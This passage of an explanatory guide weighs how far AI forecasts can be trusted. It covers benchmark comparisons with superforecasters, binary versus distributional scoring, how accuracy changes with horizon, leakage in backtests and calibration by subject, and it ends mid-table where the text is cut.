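The renter's third claim gives a 70% chance that local house prices will fall next quarter. Most tests of AI forecasting use claims like this, which give a probability for a yes-or-no question. The best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on these questions. But the renter may also want to know how far prices will move, and there is less evidence on numerical forecasts, and it is less favourable to AI.

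### AI systems against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench is a public test in which AI systems forecast future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

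The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it. The institute warns that the results may shift as more questions resolve.

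AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions first, in May 2026. Looking up a lot of data and working out past frequencies helps in answering those questions, and language models are well suited to both. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on them.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a separate contest called FutureEval. Each season it compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. For a yes/no question, Metaculus takes the probability that each team gave to what actually happened and computes

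bot team's score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the professionals beat the bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in the latest season (p = 0.935). On this scale, the bots score −9.5 if they gave 60% to the actual outcome and the professionals gave 66%. The summer gap is equivalent to the bots giving 59.8% when the professionals gave 60%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20.03 points, equivalent to 49% against 60%. The summer p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could be slightly better, but a gap as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely.

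The best individual people still have an edge over individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer season, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, bots held first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August 2026. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he concluded that they were now close.

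### An old human benchmark and a price in the question

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, has published the most detailed objections to ForecastBench. Its main complaint, made in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) and *Not So Fast* (July 2026), is that the human forecasts date from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters had many questions and little time, and they worked largely alone, although they usually do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. AI developers have since had two years to learn what the dataset questions look like.

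The people and the AI systems therefore answered different questions, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is slightly better, at −0.0220. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusually favourable mix of questions. Correcting for the mix moved their score only to −0.0179.

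The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, and questions to be answered with quantiles instead of a yes or no. There was no sign of either by early December.

FutureEval avoids much of this problem because its professionals make new forecasts each season and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large past wins in FutureEval as evidence that people were still ahead. The professionals won clearly in three of the four seasons up to mid-2025, but in spring 2026 they led by only 1.25 points, which could be due to chance.

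A second objection is that ForecastBench gives entrants a recent market price with each market question, and that price is already a good forecast. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction.

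The comparison is slightly harsh because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, while the price in the question was ten days older and a little less accurate. The institute chose the later price because entrants can look it up themselves. But 75% of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than the older price either.

The benchmark's own baseline models forecast much better when given the price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' changes to the price lowered the score.

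Matching a good market is still an achievement, and people don't beat markets easily either. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 against the market's 0.101, a skill of 0.15 relative to the market, with one race still undecided. But the result comes from 16 races on one night, and a single national swing could have shifted them all in the same direction.

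The renter's advisor probably has no prediction market in local house prices to draw on. A high score on market questions may show only that an advisor can use an existing market price. Dataset questions are a better guide to claim 3 because they resemble it and don't come with a crowd's forecast.

A good record on ordinary questions also doesn't guarantee a good record on conditional ones, such as how likely prices are to fall if the central bank raises rates. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. Experts there thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

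### One value, one probability or a full distribution

Good Judgment's remaining objection is that all of ForecastBench's questions are yes/no, while its clients usually need a range of possible values. Suppose the renter is considering a house that costs £300,000 today and asks about its price in a year. The advisor could answer in three ways:

- A point forecast names one value, such as £290,000.
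- A binary probability answers one yes/no question, such as a 30% chance that the price will be above £310,000.
- A full distribution gives the chance of every possible price. A simple one is a 20% chance of £280,000, a 50% chance of £300,000 and a 30% chance of £320,000.

You can use the distribution to calculate the probability for any yes/no question about the price, including the one about £310,000. A 30% chance of a price above £310,000 doesn't show how far above it the price might go, since it is equally compatible with £320,000 and £400,000. Testers often ask for a distribution as quantiles. The 90th percentile, for example, is the value the price should have a 90% chance of staying below.

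The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to full distributions:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the actual outcome, F(z) is the forecast chance that the outcome is at most z, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each threshold z, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most z?" The integral adds up these scores over all thresholds. A lower result is better, and it is in the same units as the forecast, here pounds.

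Suppose the house sells for £300,000. For thresholds between £280,000 and £300,000, the forecast gave a 20% chance to something that didn't happen, which adds 0.2² × 20,000 = £800. Between £300,000 and £320,000, it gave 70% to something that did happen, which adds 0.3² × 20,000 = £1,800. The CRPS is the sum, £2,600.

If the forecast had £400,000 in place of £320,000, the second part would grow to 0.3² × 100,000 = £9,000 and the CRPS to £9,800. The chance of a price above £310,000 would still be 30%, so the Brier score on that yes/no question would still be 0.09, even though the high end of the forecast would be £80,000 further from the actual price.

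### More capable models, worse distributions

This difference can reverse the ranking of AI models. Merrill, Lee and Karger, who work at the institute that runs ForecastBench, asked 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, for five quantiles of various future quantities (*Is Capability a Liability?*, 2026). They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores on a general capability index and their forecasting accuracy. The correlation is +1 if more capable models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

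The study began with Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build competing empires. Merrill and colleagues stopped each game partway, described its state to the models and asked about later turns. Some questions were binary, such as whether the Romans would have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60, and others asked for a probability distribution over the amount. More capable models did better on the binary questions, with a correlation of +0.45 between capability and performance. On the distribution questions, they did better than less capable models at the shortest horizon but worse at the longest.

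The same reversal appeared in other data where growth speeds up and then breaks.

| Quantity | Horizon | Correlation between capability and accuracy, by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv games | Shortest | +0.67 |
| Freeciv games | Longest | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | Up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| US house prices from December 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
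| Consumer prices in hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |

Merrill and colleagues also tested models on artificial series that grew in a straight line before falling. More capable models did better on these, with a correlation of +0.61. The researchers call this correlation null in an appendix, but more capable models didn't do worse by either account, so a fall alone doesn't cause the reversal. More capable models are better at detecting accelerating growth, and they raise the top of their forecast range to follow it while leaving the bottom almost unchanged. When growth stops, the top is far too high.

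A comparison of two sizes of Llama 3.1, each with and without the further training that turns a model into an assistant, showed a similar pattern. On simulated epidemics, greater size and the further training each made long-range probability forecasts worse. The further training made the score at least ten times worse on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and on 63% for the larger one.

The real-world results need more caution. Merrill and colleagues chose the house-price, COVID-19 and hyperinflation series because they knew the trend had broken. In such a sample, a model that assigns a reasonable probability to continued growth will look worse than one that assigns it none. The measles data avoid part of this problem because they cover every season for 35 years, whether mild or severe.

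The main tests also gave the models only unlabelled numbers, whereas a renter would tell an advisor that the numbers were house prices. Adding one sentence saying that the measles series showed a communicable disease weakened the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country and start date of the COVID-19 series changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, and naming the city removed the reversal for house prices. Some of this improvement could come from training data that covers what happened next, which an advisor forecasting today's market would not have. For example, a model that recognises American house prices up to 2005 may also have been trained on information about the crash that followed.

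Context didn't help with hyperinflation, even though the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. The study doesn't include models released since spring 2026, so the pattern may have changed.

### How the same forecasts can be better and worse

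Merrill and colleagues took the quantile forecasts for four quantities that often fall during a Freeciv game and worked out the yes/no probability that each forecast implied. The forecasts improved with capability when scored as yes/no answers (+0.50) but got worse when scored by CRPS (−0.51), so the reversal doesn't come from asking two different questions.

Suppose, for example, that house prices have been rising quickly in ten cities. Three years later, they are unchanged in eight and 30% higher in the other two. Each of three models had made one forecast and applied it to all ten cities. The yes/no question is whether prices will rise by more than 15%.

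| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for each city | No change | 80% no change, 20% a rise of 100% | 80% no change, 20% a rise of 30% |
| Chance of a rise above 15% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Average Brier score | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Average CRPS (percentage points) | 6.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Average rise implied by the forecast | 0% | 20% | 6% |

Model B beats Model A on the yes/no question because its forecast of how often prices keep rising is right, but it has a worse CRPS because its forecast of how far they rise is wrong. It includes a 20% chance of a rise above 50%, 70% or 90%. No rise that large happened anywhere, and CRPS counts the error at each of those levels. Model C has the same Brier score as Model B and the best CRPS of the three.

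A tester could expose Model B's weakness by asking whether the rise will exceed 50%, so the problem is more the choice of threshold than the Brier score itself. But the threshold may have to be extreme to reveal such a weakness. For the 16-week measles forecasts, Merrill and colleagues tried thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual case counts, and more capable models had better Brier scores at every one. The weakness therefore seems to appear mostly at levels that few outcomes reached.

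More capable models even had better-calibrated upper quantiles. A 90th percentile should be above the outcome 90% of the time, and theirs came closer to that. The average across models was 61% in the longest Freeciv forecasts and only 21% in the 16-week measles forecasts. This check ignores how far the quantile is from the outcome. An underestimate can miss by no more than the actual number of cases, but an overestimate has no limit, so a few enormous overestimates can dominate a model's average CRPS. On measles, three Mistral models had an average CRPS of about 390 to 420 cases, while o4-mini and two other models averaged more than 100,000.

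### Ranges that are too narrow

Specialised forecasting models have a different problem with ranges. Time-series foundation models learn from very large collections of past data, such as web traffic and weather readings, and forecast new series without further training. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested six of them against classical statistical methods on seven groups of series. All the outcomes date from 2026, after every model was released, so none could have memorised them.

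The pretrained models gave the best point forecasts in five of the seven groups, but their ranges were too narrow. An 80% interval should contain the outcome 80% of the time, but theirs averaged 71% to 75% across the seven groups, depending on the model. Only one of the 42 combinations of model and group exceeded 80%. Three classical methods had ranges that were too wide, averaging 85% to 89%. Each group had only one forecast date, so a single unusual month could have affected many series at once, but the pretrained models' ranges were too narrow in every group.

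Wider intervals are not necessarily better. On most groups the pretrained models still had better overall scores for their quantile forecasts, because their ranges were better placed. A user can also correct an interval that is consistently too narrow. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution and an "80%" interval really covers 73%, making it about 16% wider restores 80% coverage. No adjustment this simple would fix Model B, because its range is already too wide at the top.

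### What a yes/no record implies about a numerical forecast

A good record on yes/no questions supports trust in similar yes/no claims. If an advisor has been well calibrated on whether local prices will fall next quarter, a renter has reason to believe it when it gives a 70% chance of a fall. That record is much weaker evidence for the advisor's estimates of how far prices will fall, because very different distributions of price changes can give the same 70%.

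The missing information can change a decision. Model B is perfectly calibrated about the chance of a rise above 15%, but its forecast implies an average rise of 20%, when the actual average is 6%. On a £300,000 house, that means an expected gain of £60,000 instead of £18,000. A buyer who used the forecast to decide how much to borrow could borrow far too much.

AI's numerical forecasts aren't always worse than its yes/no forecasts. In Metaculus's spring 2026 season, the bot team was behind the professionals by 2.51 points on yes/no questions but ahead by 3.47 on numerical ones. There were only 27 numerical questions, and the site rejects forecasts that put almost no probability within a set range, which protects bots from their worst errors. The questions also resolved within a few months and asked about quantities that rarely grow explosively, such as the price of petrol.

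Before relying on a numerical forecast, a user can look for accelerating growth and ask for the chance of extreme outcomes as well as likely ones. If the renter asked Model B how likely prices were to double within three years, the output would have to be 20%, which the renter could compare with how often prices have doubled that quickly before.

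## Near and far horizons

The renter's third claim is a forecast for one quarter ahead, and the fourth is for ten years ahead. Most people would trust the nearer forecast more, and on any single question they would usually be right, because less can happen before the outcome. But records that mix different questions can show the opposite, and some things are easier to predict over ten years than over three months. How fast accuracy falls with a longer horizon depends on the process behind the outcome.

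### How predictability fades

Suppose that quarterly house-price growth in the renter's area tends to return to its average, μ. Each quarter it keeps a fraction φ of its distance from the average, where φ is between 0 and 1, and takes on a random shock ε:

x(t+1) − μ = φ(x(t) − μ) + ε(t+1)

Applying this rule h times gives growth h quarters from now:

x(t+h) − μ = φ^h (x(t) − μ) + the effect of shocks that arrive after today

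Only the first term on the right is knowable today. Multiplying a quantity by φ^h multiplies its variance by φ^(2h), so the share of the variance in growth that anyone can forecast h quarters ahead is φ^(2h). A better forecaster can't raise this share, because the rest comes from shocks that haven't happened yet.

In an invented example, φ is 0.9, growth averages 1% a quarter with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and this quarter it is 3%. The typical error in the table is the standard deviation of the forecast errors.

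| Quarters ahead | Share of variance that can be forecast | Best forecast of growth | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 2.8% | 0.9 points |
| 6 | 28% | 2.1% | 1.7 points |
| 12 | 8% | 1.6% | 1.9 points |

Someone who knew only the average would typically be off by 2 points at every horizon, so by the twelfth quarter the best possible forecaster does barely better. The structural claim that growth returns to 1%, with a tenth of the gap closing each quarter, stays true throughout.

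Distant forecasts depend more on the structural claim than near ones do. If an advisor wrongly believes that growth averages 1.5%, its forecast for next quarter is off by only 0.05 points, because that forecast mostly reflects current growth. Its forecast for twelve quarters ahead is off by 0.36 points. A good record on next-quarter forecasts is therefore weak evidence that the advisor is right about average growth, which matters more to the twelve-quarter forecast.

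The same number of quarters can be a near horizon for one variable and a far one for another. When φ is 0.99, 79% of the variance can still be forecast twelve quarters ahead. When φ is 0.5, only 25% can be forecast one quarter ahead, and almost none can be forecast six quarters ahead.

### Trends, slow change and chaos

The level of house prices behaves differently from their growth, because it has no fixed average to return to. Suppose prices rise by 1% a quarter on average, with independent shocks with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The chance of a rise over one quarter is 60%. Over ten years, or 40 quarters, the expected rise is 40 points (ignoring compounding), but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time, to 25 points, so the chance of a rise is 94%.

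As long as the trend continues, an advisor could reasonably be more confident in the renter's fourth claim than in the third, but only about the direction of the change. The typical error in the size of the change has grown from 4 points to 25.

Some variables, such as national borders, rarely change. If a border has a 1% chance of moving each year, a forecast of "no change" is right 99% of the time over one year, 95% over five and 78% over 25. These are good scores for long-range forecasts, but a forecaster can achieve them without knowing anything about the country.

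In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. Suppose an error of 0.1 degrees in today's temperature doubles every two days. After about 13 days the error reaches 10 degrees, and the forecast is no better than a guess. Measuring today's temperature ten times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by less than a week. Yet a forecaster can say years in advance that July will be warmer than January, because that depends on the seasons and not on today's weather.

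### Why distant forecasts can look more accurate

PredictionBook is a website where hobbyists record forecasts and judge the outcomes themselves. The research organisation Rethink Priorities analysed 47,548 of these forecasts and found that long-range forecasts were more accurate. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for forecasts made less than a year before the outcome and 0.140 for those made more than five years before.

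This is probably because people ask easier questions about the distant future. An earlier analysis of the same site found that forecasts were more accurate on questions that stayed open longer, although on any given question, early forecasts were less accurate than late ones.

In an invented example, both easy and hard questions are harder to answer a year ahead than a month ahead, but the year-ahead sample contains more easy questions.

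| | Month ahead | Year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions answered correctly | 95% | 90% |
| Hard questions answered correctly | 70% | 60% |
| Share of questions that are easy | 20% | 80% |
| All questions answered correctly | 75% | 84% |

If both horizons had equal numbers of easy and hard questions, total accuracy would be 82.5% at the near horizon and 75% at a year ahead, so the nearer answers would be more accurate, as expected. A user who relied on the published 84% but asked only hard questions would get correct answers to 60% of the year-ahead ones.

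The PredictionBook scores fit this explanation. If the forecasters had been perfectly calibrated, their probabilities would have scored an average of 0.138 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.118 for those more than five years ahead. Their actual scores were worse by 0.024 and 0.022. Nearly all the improvement at the longer range therefore came from probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, which forecasters can give without losing accuracy only when the questions are easier.

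On Metaculus, where moderators decide the outcomes, users' combined forecast became slightly less accurate with distance, as its Brier score rose from 0.151 at under a year to 0.169 at the longest horizons. Accuracy changed in opposite directions on the two sites as the horizon grew, but on both, events happened less often than people forecast, and the difference was larger at long horizons.

Rethink Priorities used half of the PredictionBook forecasts by experienced users to fit a correction for each range of horizons. The corrections lowered a stated 70% to 64% for horizons under a year and to 49% for horizons over five years. They are rough, because the long-range forecasts in the other half were still not well calibrated after adjustment. They are also unlikely to suit every kind of question. Most PredictionBook questions ask whether a particular thing will happen, and people may forget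 how rarely such things happen. The renter's fourth claim is that prices will do what they usually do, so lowering its probability similarly could make the forecast less accurate.

A tester can measure the effect of the horizon itself by scoring repeated forecasts on the same questions or by comparing each forecast with a reference forecast made at the same moment. Recent tests of AI systems have used both methods.

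### AI forecasts over days and months

In Prophet Arena, the test based on prediction markets, models forecast each event at several times before its outcome. Yang and colleagues found that the models and the market both became more accurate as the outcome approached. Several leading models were more accurate than the market when the outcome was far off, but less accurate near the end.

Raw scores alone would not show this reversal. Suppose a model's Brier score improves from 0.20 a week ahead to 0.08 a few hours ahead, while the market's improves from 0.21 to 0.05. The model has become more accurate, but its skill relative to the market has fallen from 0.05 to −0.6.

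Yang and colleagues suggest that models are good at combining background knowledge when there is little news, while traders react faster once news breaks. In some sports, trading continues during the match, so the researchers left forecasts from the last three hours out of their main results. The models also had access to the market price when forecasting, so their early lead means they improved on that price. They might not have done as well without it.

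"Far ahead" means a fairly short time here. Sport made up 76% of the events, and the researchers' example compares a week before an event with a few hours before it. The models also date from 2025, so newer ones may react better to late news.

Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, tested newer models on 66 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, from April to September 2026. The models forecast each question at six points, when 100%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the time to its outcome remained. The questions were the same at every point, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the results. The models made each forecast once with recent news and once without. The table gives Brier scores at four of the six points.

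| Model | News | 100% of time left | 60% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.434 | 0.388 | 0.322 | 0.255 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 0.478 | 0.490 | 0.509 | 0.517 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 0.417 | 0.410 | 0.327 | 0.288 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.432 | 0.440 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 0.09, so small differences between neighbouring points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Forecasts made with news improved steadily as the outcome approached, while those made without it stayed about the same or became slightly worse. A shorter horizon helped only because the models had newer information, so a renter whose advisor can't look up current information would gain little by waiting a month and asking again.

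The scores are worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster can earn on yes/no questions by always answering 50%, but the two are not directly comparable because Tan and colleagues scored the probability that a model gave to the outcome that occurred. If a question has four equally likely answers, even an ideal forecaster scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56. The change in scores over time is therefore more informative than their level.

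*LEAF* also shows how a change in the question can be mistaken for an effect of the horizon. Given news, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the weather trend correctly 68% of the time at three days and 78% at seven. But when it forecast hourly weather values, its average error was 18% larger at seven days than at three. The model did better on seven-day trends because they were easier to classify than three-day trends, not because it was better at predicting more distant weather.

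Share prices show the difference between accuracy and skill, which is how much a forecast improves on a simple baseline. Repeating the last price gave an average error of 2.5% three days ahead and 3.6% seven days ahead. Every model that Tan and colleagues tested on prices did worse than this at both horizons, so although accuracy fell with distance, the models had no skill even at three days.

### Forty-eight steps ahead

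The longest horizons in recent AI tests come from programs that forecast series of numbers. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) compared TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model that Google released in August 2026, with classical statistical methods. They generated artificial series from nine known processes, so the model could not have seen the data before.

For each kind of series, the researchers divided each method's error by the best method's error. The table gives the largest ratio for TimesFM-3 and for AutoARIMA, a program that automatically chooses and fits a classical model. The table leaves out one process, in which growth levels off.

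| Steps ahead | TimesFM-3, worst case | AutoARIMA, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 1.31 | 2.11 |
| 13 to 24 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| 25 to 48 | 1.80 | 1.41 |

TimesFM-3 was the safer choice for the first 24 steps, or two years of monthly data, and AutoARIMA was safer after that. But TimesFM-3 typically stayed slightly closer to the best method, even at the longest horizons. A user who chose a forecaster by its average error would therefore keep TimesFM-3, while one who most wanted to avoid a large mistake would switch to AutoARIMA after step 24.

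In the longest series from the process that levels off, growth had already stopped near 200 when the forecast began, but TimesFM-3 forecast a decline to 128 by step 48. Two other pretrained models also forecast declines. TimesFM-3's average error was more than seven times that of repeating the last value. Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish why. Language models made the opposite error in Freeciv and on house prices, where they predicted that fast growth would continue after it had stopped.

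The forecast ranges also became slightly less reliable. TimesFM-3's 80% ranges contained the outcome 78.8% of the time over the first 12 steps and 76.0% over the last 24. AutoARIMA's coverage fell from 76.0% to 72.0%.

The longest test on real data was much shorter. Ebrahim and colleagues had the programs forecast 101 monthly economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, using data up to December 2024. They found no statistically clear difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods. A few large misses raised TimesFM-3's average error, including cases where it projected the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates forward and predicted much larger cuts than followed. Such a forecast could easily have misled someone planning a mortgage. The 18 months tested are less than a sixth of the period the renter's fourth claim covers.

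### Testing the past instead of waiting

An AI model released in 2026 cannot have a ten-year record until 2036, and by then few people will still be using it. Testers can avoid the wait with a backtest, in which they give a model information up to a past date and ask what happened next. For example, they could describe the housing market of 2010 and ask for prices in 2020.

The problem is leakage, when information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. For example, a model trained on text from 2025 has been trained on accounts of the 2010s. Tan and colleagues measured the effect by asking models whether share prices would rise, fall or stay about level. They compared answers for January 2023 to June 2024, before the models' training ended, with answers for October 2025 to April 2026, after it ended. Random guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time.

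| Model | Horizon | Right before training ended | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 day | 67% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 months | 92% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 day | 45% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 months | 83% | 42% |

Leakage raised the scores most at the long horizon, probably because text about a company is more likely to record how its shares did over half a year than on a particular day. On new data, Claude Opus 4.6's scores for six-month and one-day forecasts are only four points apart, but in the backtest it appeared far better at six-month forecasts.

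Some of the gap could have other causes. The market differed between the two periods, and the one-day tests used larger companies than the six-month tests. But 92% accuracy on six-month share prices is hard to explain without memory.

Choosing events from after the end of training removes this kind of leakage, but web search can introduce another. A search for news before a certain date may return a later article with the wrong date, or an earlier one that has since been updated. Specialists who checked 500 of *LEAF*'s samples found information from the future in 43 (8.6%). After two AI systems checked the dates and threw out anything they disagreed about, the number fell to eight (1.6%). Most of the remaining cases were off by only a day.

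Public collections of numerical data have a similar problem. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a review of 401 datasets used to test 22 pretrained forecasting models. Only about 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data.

A developer could prevent the first kind of leakage by training a model only on material from before 2010 and testing it on the following decade. But that model would have much less data to learn from than today's advisors, so its record might not apply to them. A backtest of a current model can still reveal a weakness, since a model that fails with the answer in its training data is unlikely to do better without it. A good score is much harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the answers in training.

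### What people have predicted over 25 years

For horizons of many years, the best evidence comes from human forecasters, but it is scarce because many old predictions can't be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that old predictions are often too vague to judge. Precise ones can also be impossible to check, for instance because the agency that measured the quantity has since stopped doing so.

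Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts collected as a sideline to the project behind *Expert Political Judgment*. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also did this for changes to national borders. The last outcomes became known in 2022. The researchers chose variables that change slowly but sometimes change, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

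In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues reported how well these forecasts distinguished events that happened from events that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

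The same people answered the same questions at each horizon, so easier long-range questions can't explain these figures. Nuclear weapons specialists forecast almost as accurately at 25 years as at five. Both groups became clearly worse at forecasting borders over longer horizons, and specialists had no consistent advantage there. Even the hardest forecasts about nuclear weapons scored higher than the easiest ones about borders, so the subject mattered more than the number of years.

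Tetlock and colleagues adopt the political scientist Daniel Treisman's argument that long-range forecasting works where causes are regular. To build a nuclear weapon, a country needs certain technical means and leaders with reasons to want one. Borders, however, change for many different reasons, so someone who understands separatism in Canada may know little about Sri Lanka. If this is right, a sound structural explanation can support a long-range forecast only where the same few causes operate for decades.

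The evidence on nuclear weapons comes from very few events. Of the 23 places in the 25-year forecasts, only India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. Specialists gave these three an average chance of 71% to 75%, compared with 51% to 54% from the other forecasters. The specialists also gave Iran 52%. In their 2023 paper, Tetlock and colleagues found that the specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had built a bomb, but they expect that it would have vanished quickly if other countries in the region had followed. They also list small samples, a crude definition of expertise and a rushed schedule among the study's weaknesses.

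The paper does offer a check that a user can apply to an AI advisor today. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A constant 1% annual risk of nuclear war becomes a 63% risk over a century. People who add the annual risks instead get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. Suppose an advisor gives a 10% chance that a country's borders will change within five years. At a constant risk, the chance within 25 years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If the advisor gives 12% for the 25 years, it should be able to explain why nearly all the risk falls in the first five. Passing this check shows only that the forecasts are consistent, since the original 10% may still be wrong.

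### Does a good near-term record help?

A user might hope to identify trustworthy long-range forecasts by checking which people or systems have been accurate in the short run. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a partial test, because its 169 specialists and superforecasters forecast both near-term developments and the risk of global catastrophes by 2100. The two groups disagreed about the long-term risks, especially those from AI, which worried the specialists more. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views.

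By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about any of the long-term risks. Their near-term records therefore couldn't settle the disagreement about 2100.

This doesn't show that near-term accuracy is useless for judging long-range forecasts, because nobody can yet check whether the better short-term forecasters were also more accurate about 2100. The near-term scores may also be a poor measure of skill. On average, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, which kept to their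 trends.

Forecasters still made some large errors over three years. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the rule that extended the trend. The next questions resolve in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute can compare the same people's accuracy over three and eight years.

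## Domains: where reliability differs and where the difference is noise

In the 25-year forecasts of world politics, the subject mattered more than how far ahead they looked. A user might therefore base trust on a claim's domain, or subject area, such as law, sport or housing. AI systems' scores often differ widely between domains. Some of these differences recur when testers use new questions, but others come from just a few answers.

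### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

An advisor's confidence can be more useful in a domain where its answers are less accurate. In this invented example, an advisor answers 100 questions on tax law and 100 on local history.

| | Tax law | Local history |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 96% on 50 answers, 24% on 50 | 90% on all 100 |
| Right answers | 48 of the first 50, 12 of the others | 90 |
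| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Discrimination (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The advisor is perfectly calibrated in both domains. A user who acts only on answers with at least 90% confidence will act on 50 tax answers, 4% of which are wrong. The same user will act on all 100 local history answers, 10% of which are wrong.

If the advisor had stated 70% and 10% on the tax questions instead, anyone with a record of outcomes could correct the 70% to 96%. The same kind of correction wouldn't help with local history, because the advisor states the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

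### Exam questions in six subject groups

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured discrimination by subject in 33 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 1,500 questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Cacioli sorted the subjects into six groups, drew 250 questions from each, and asked every model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

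| Subject group | Average discrimination | Models in which it ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 |
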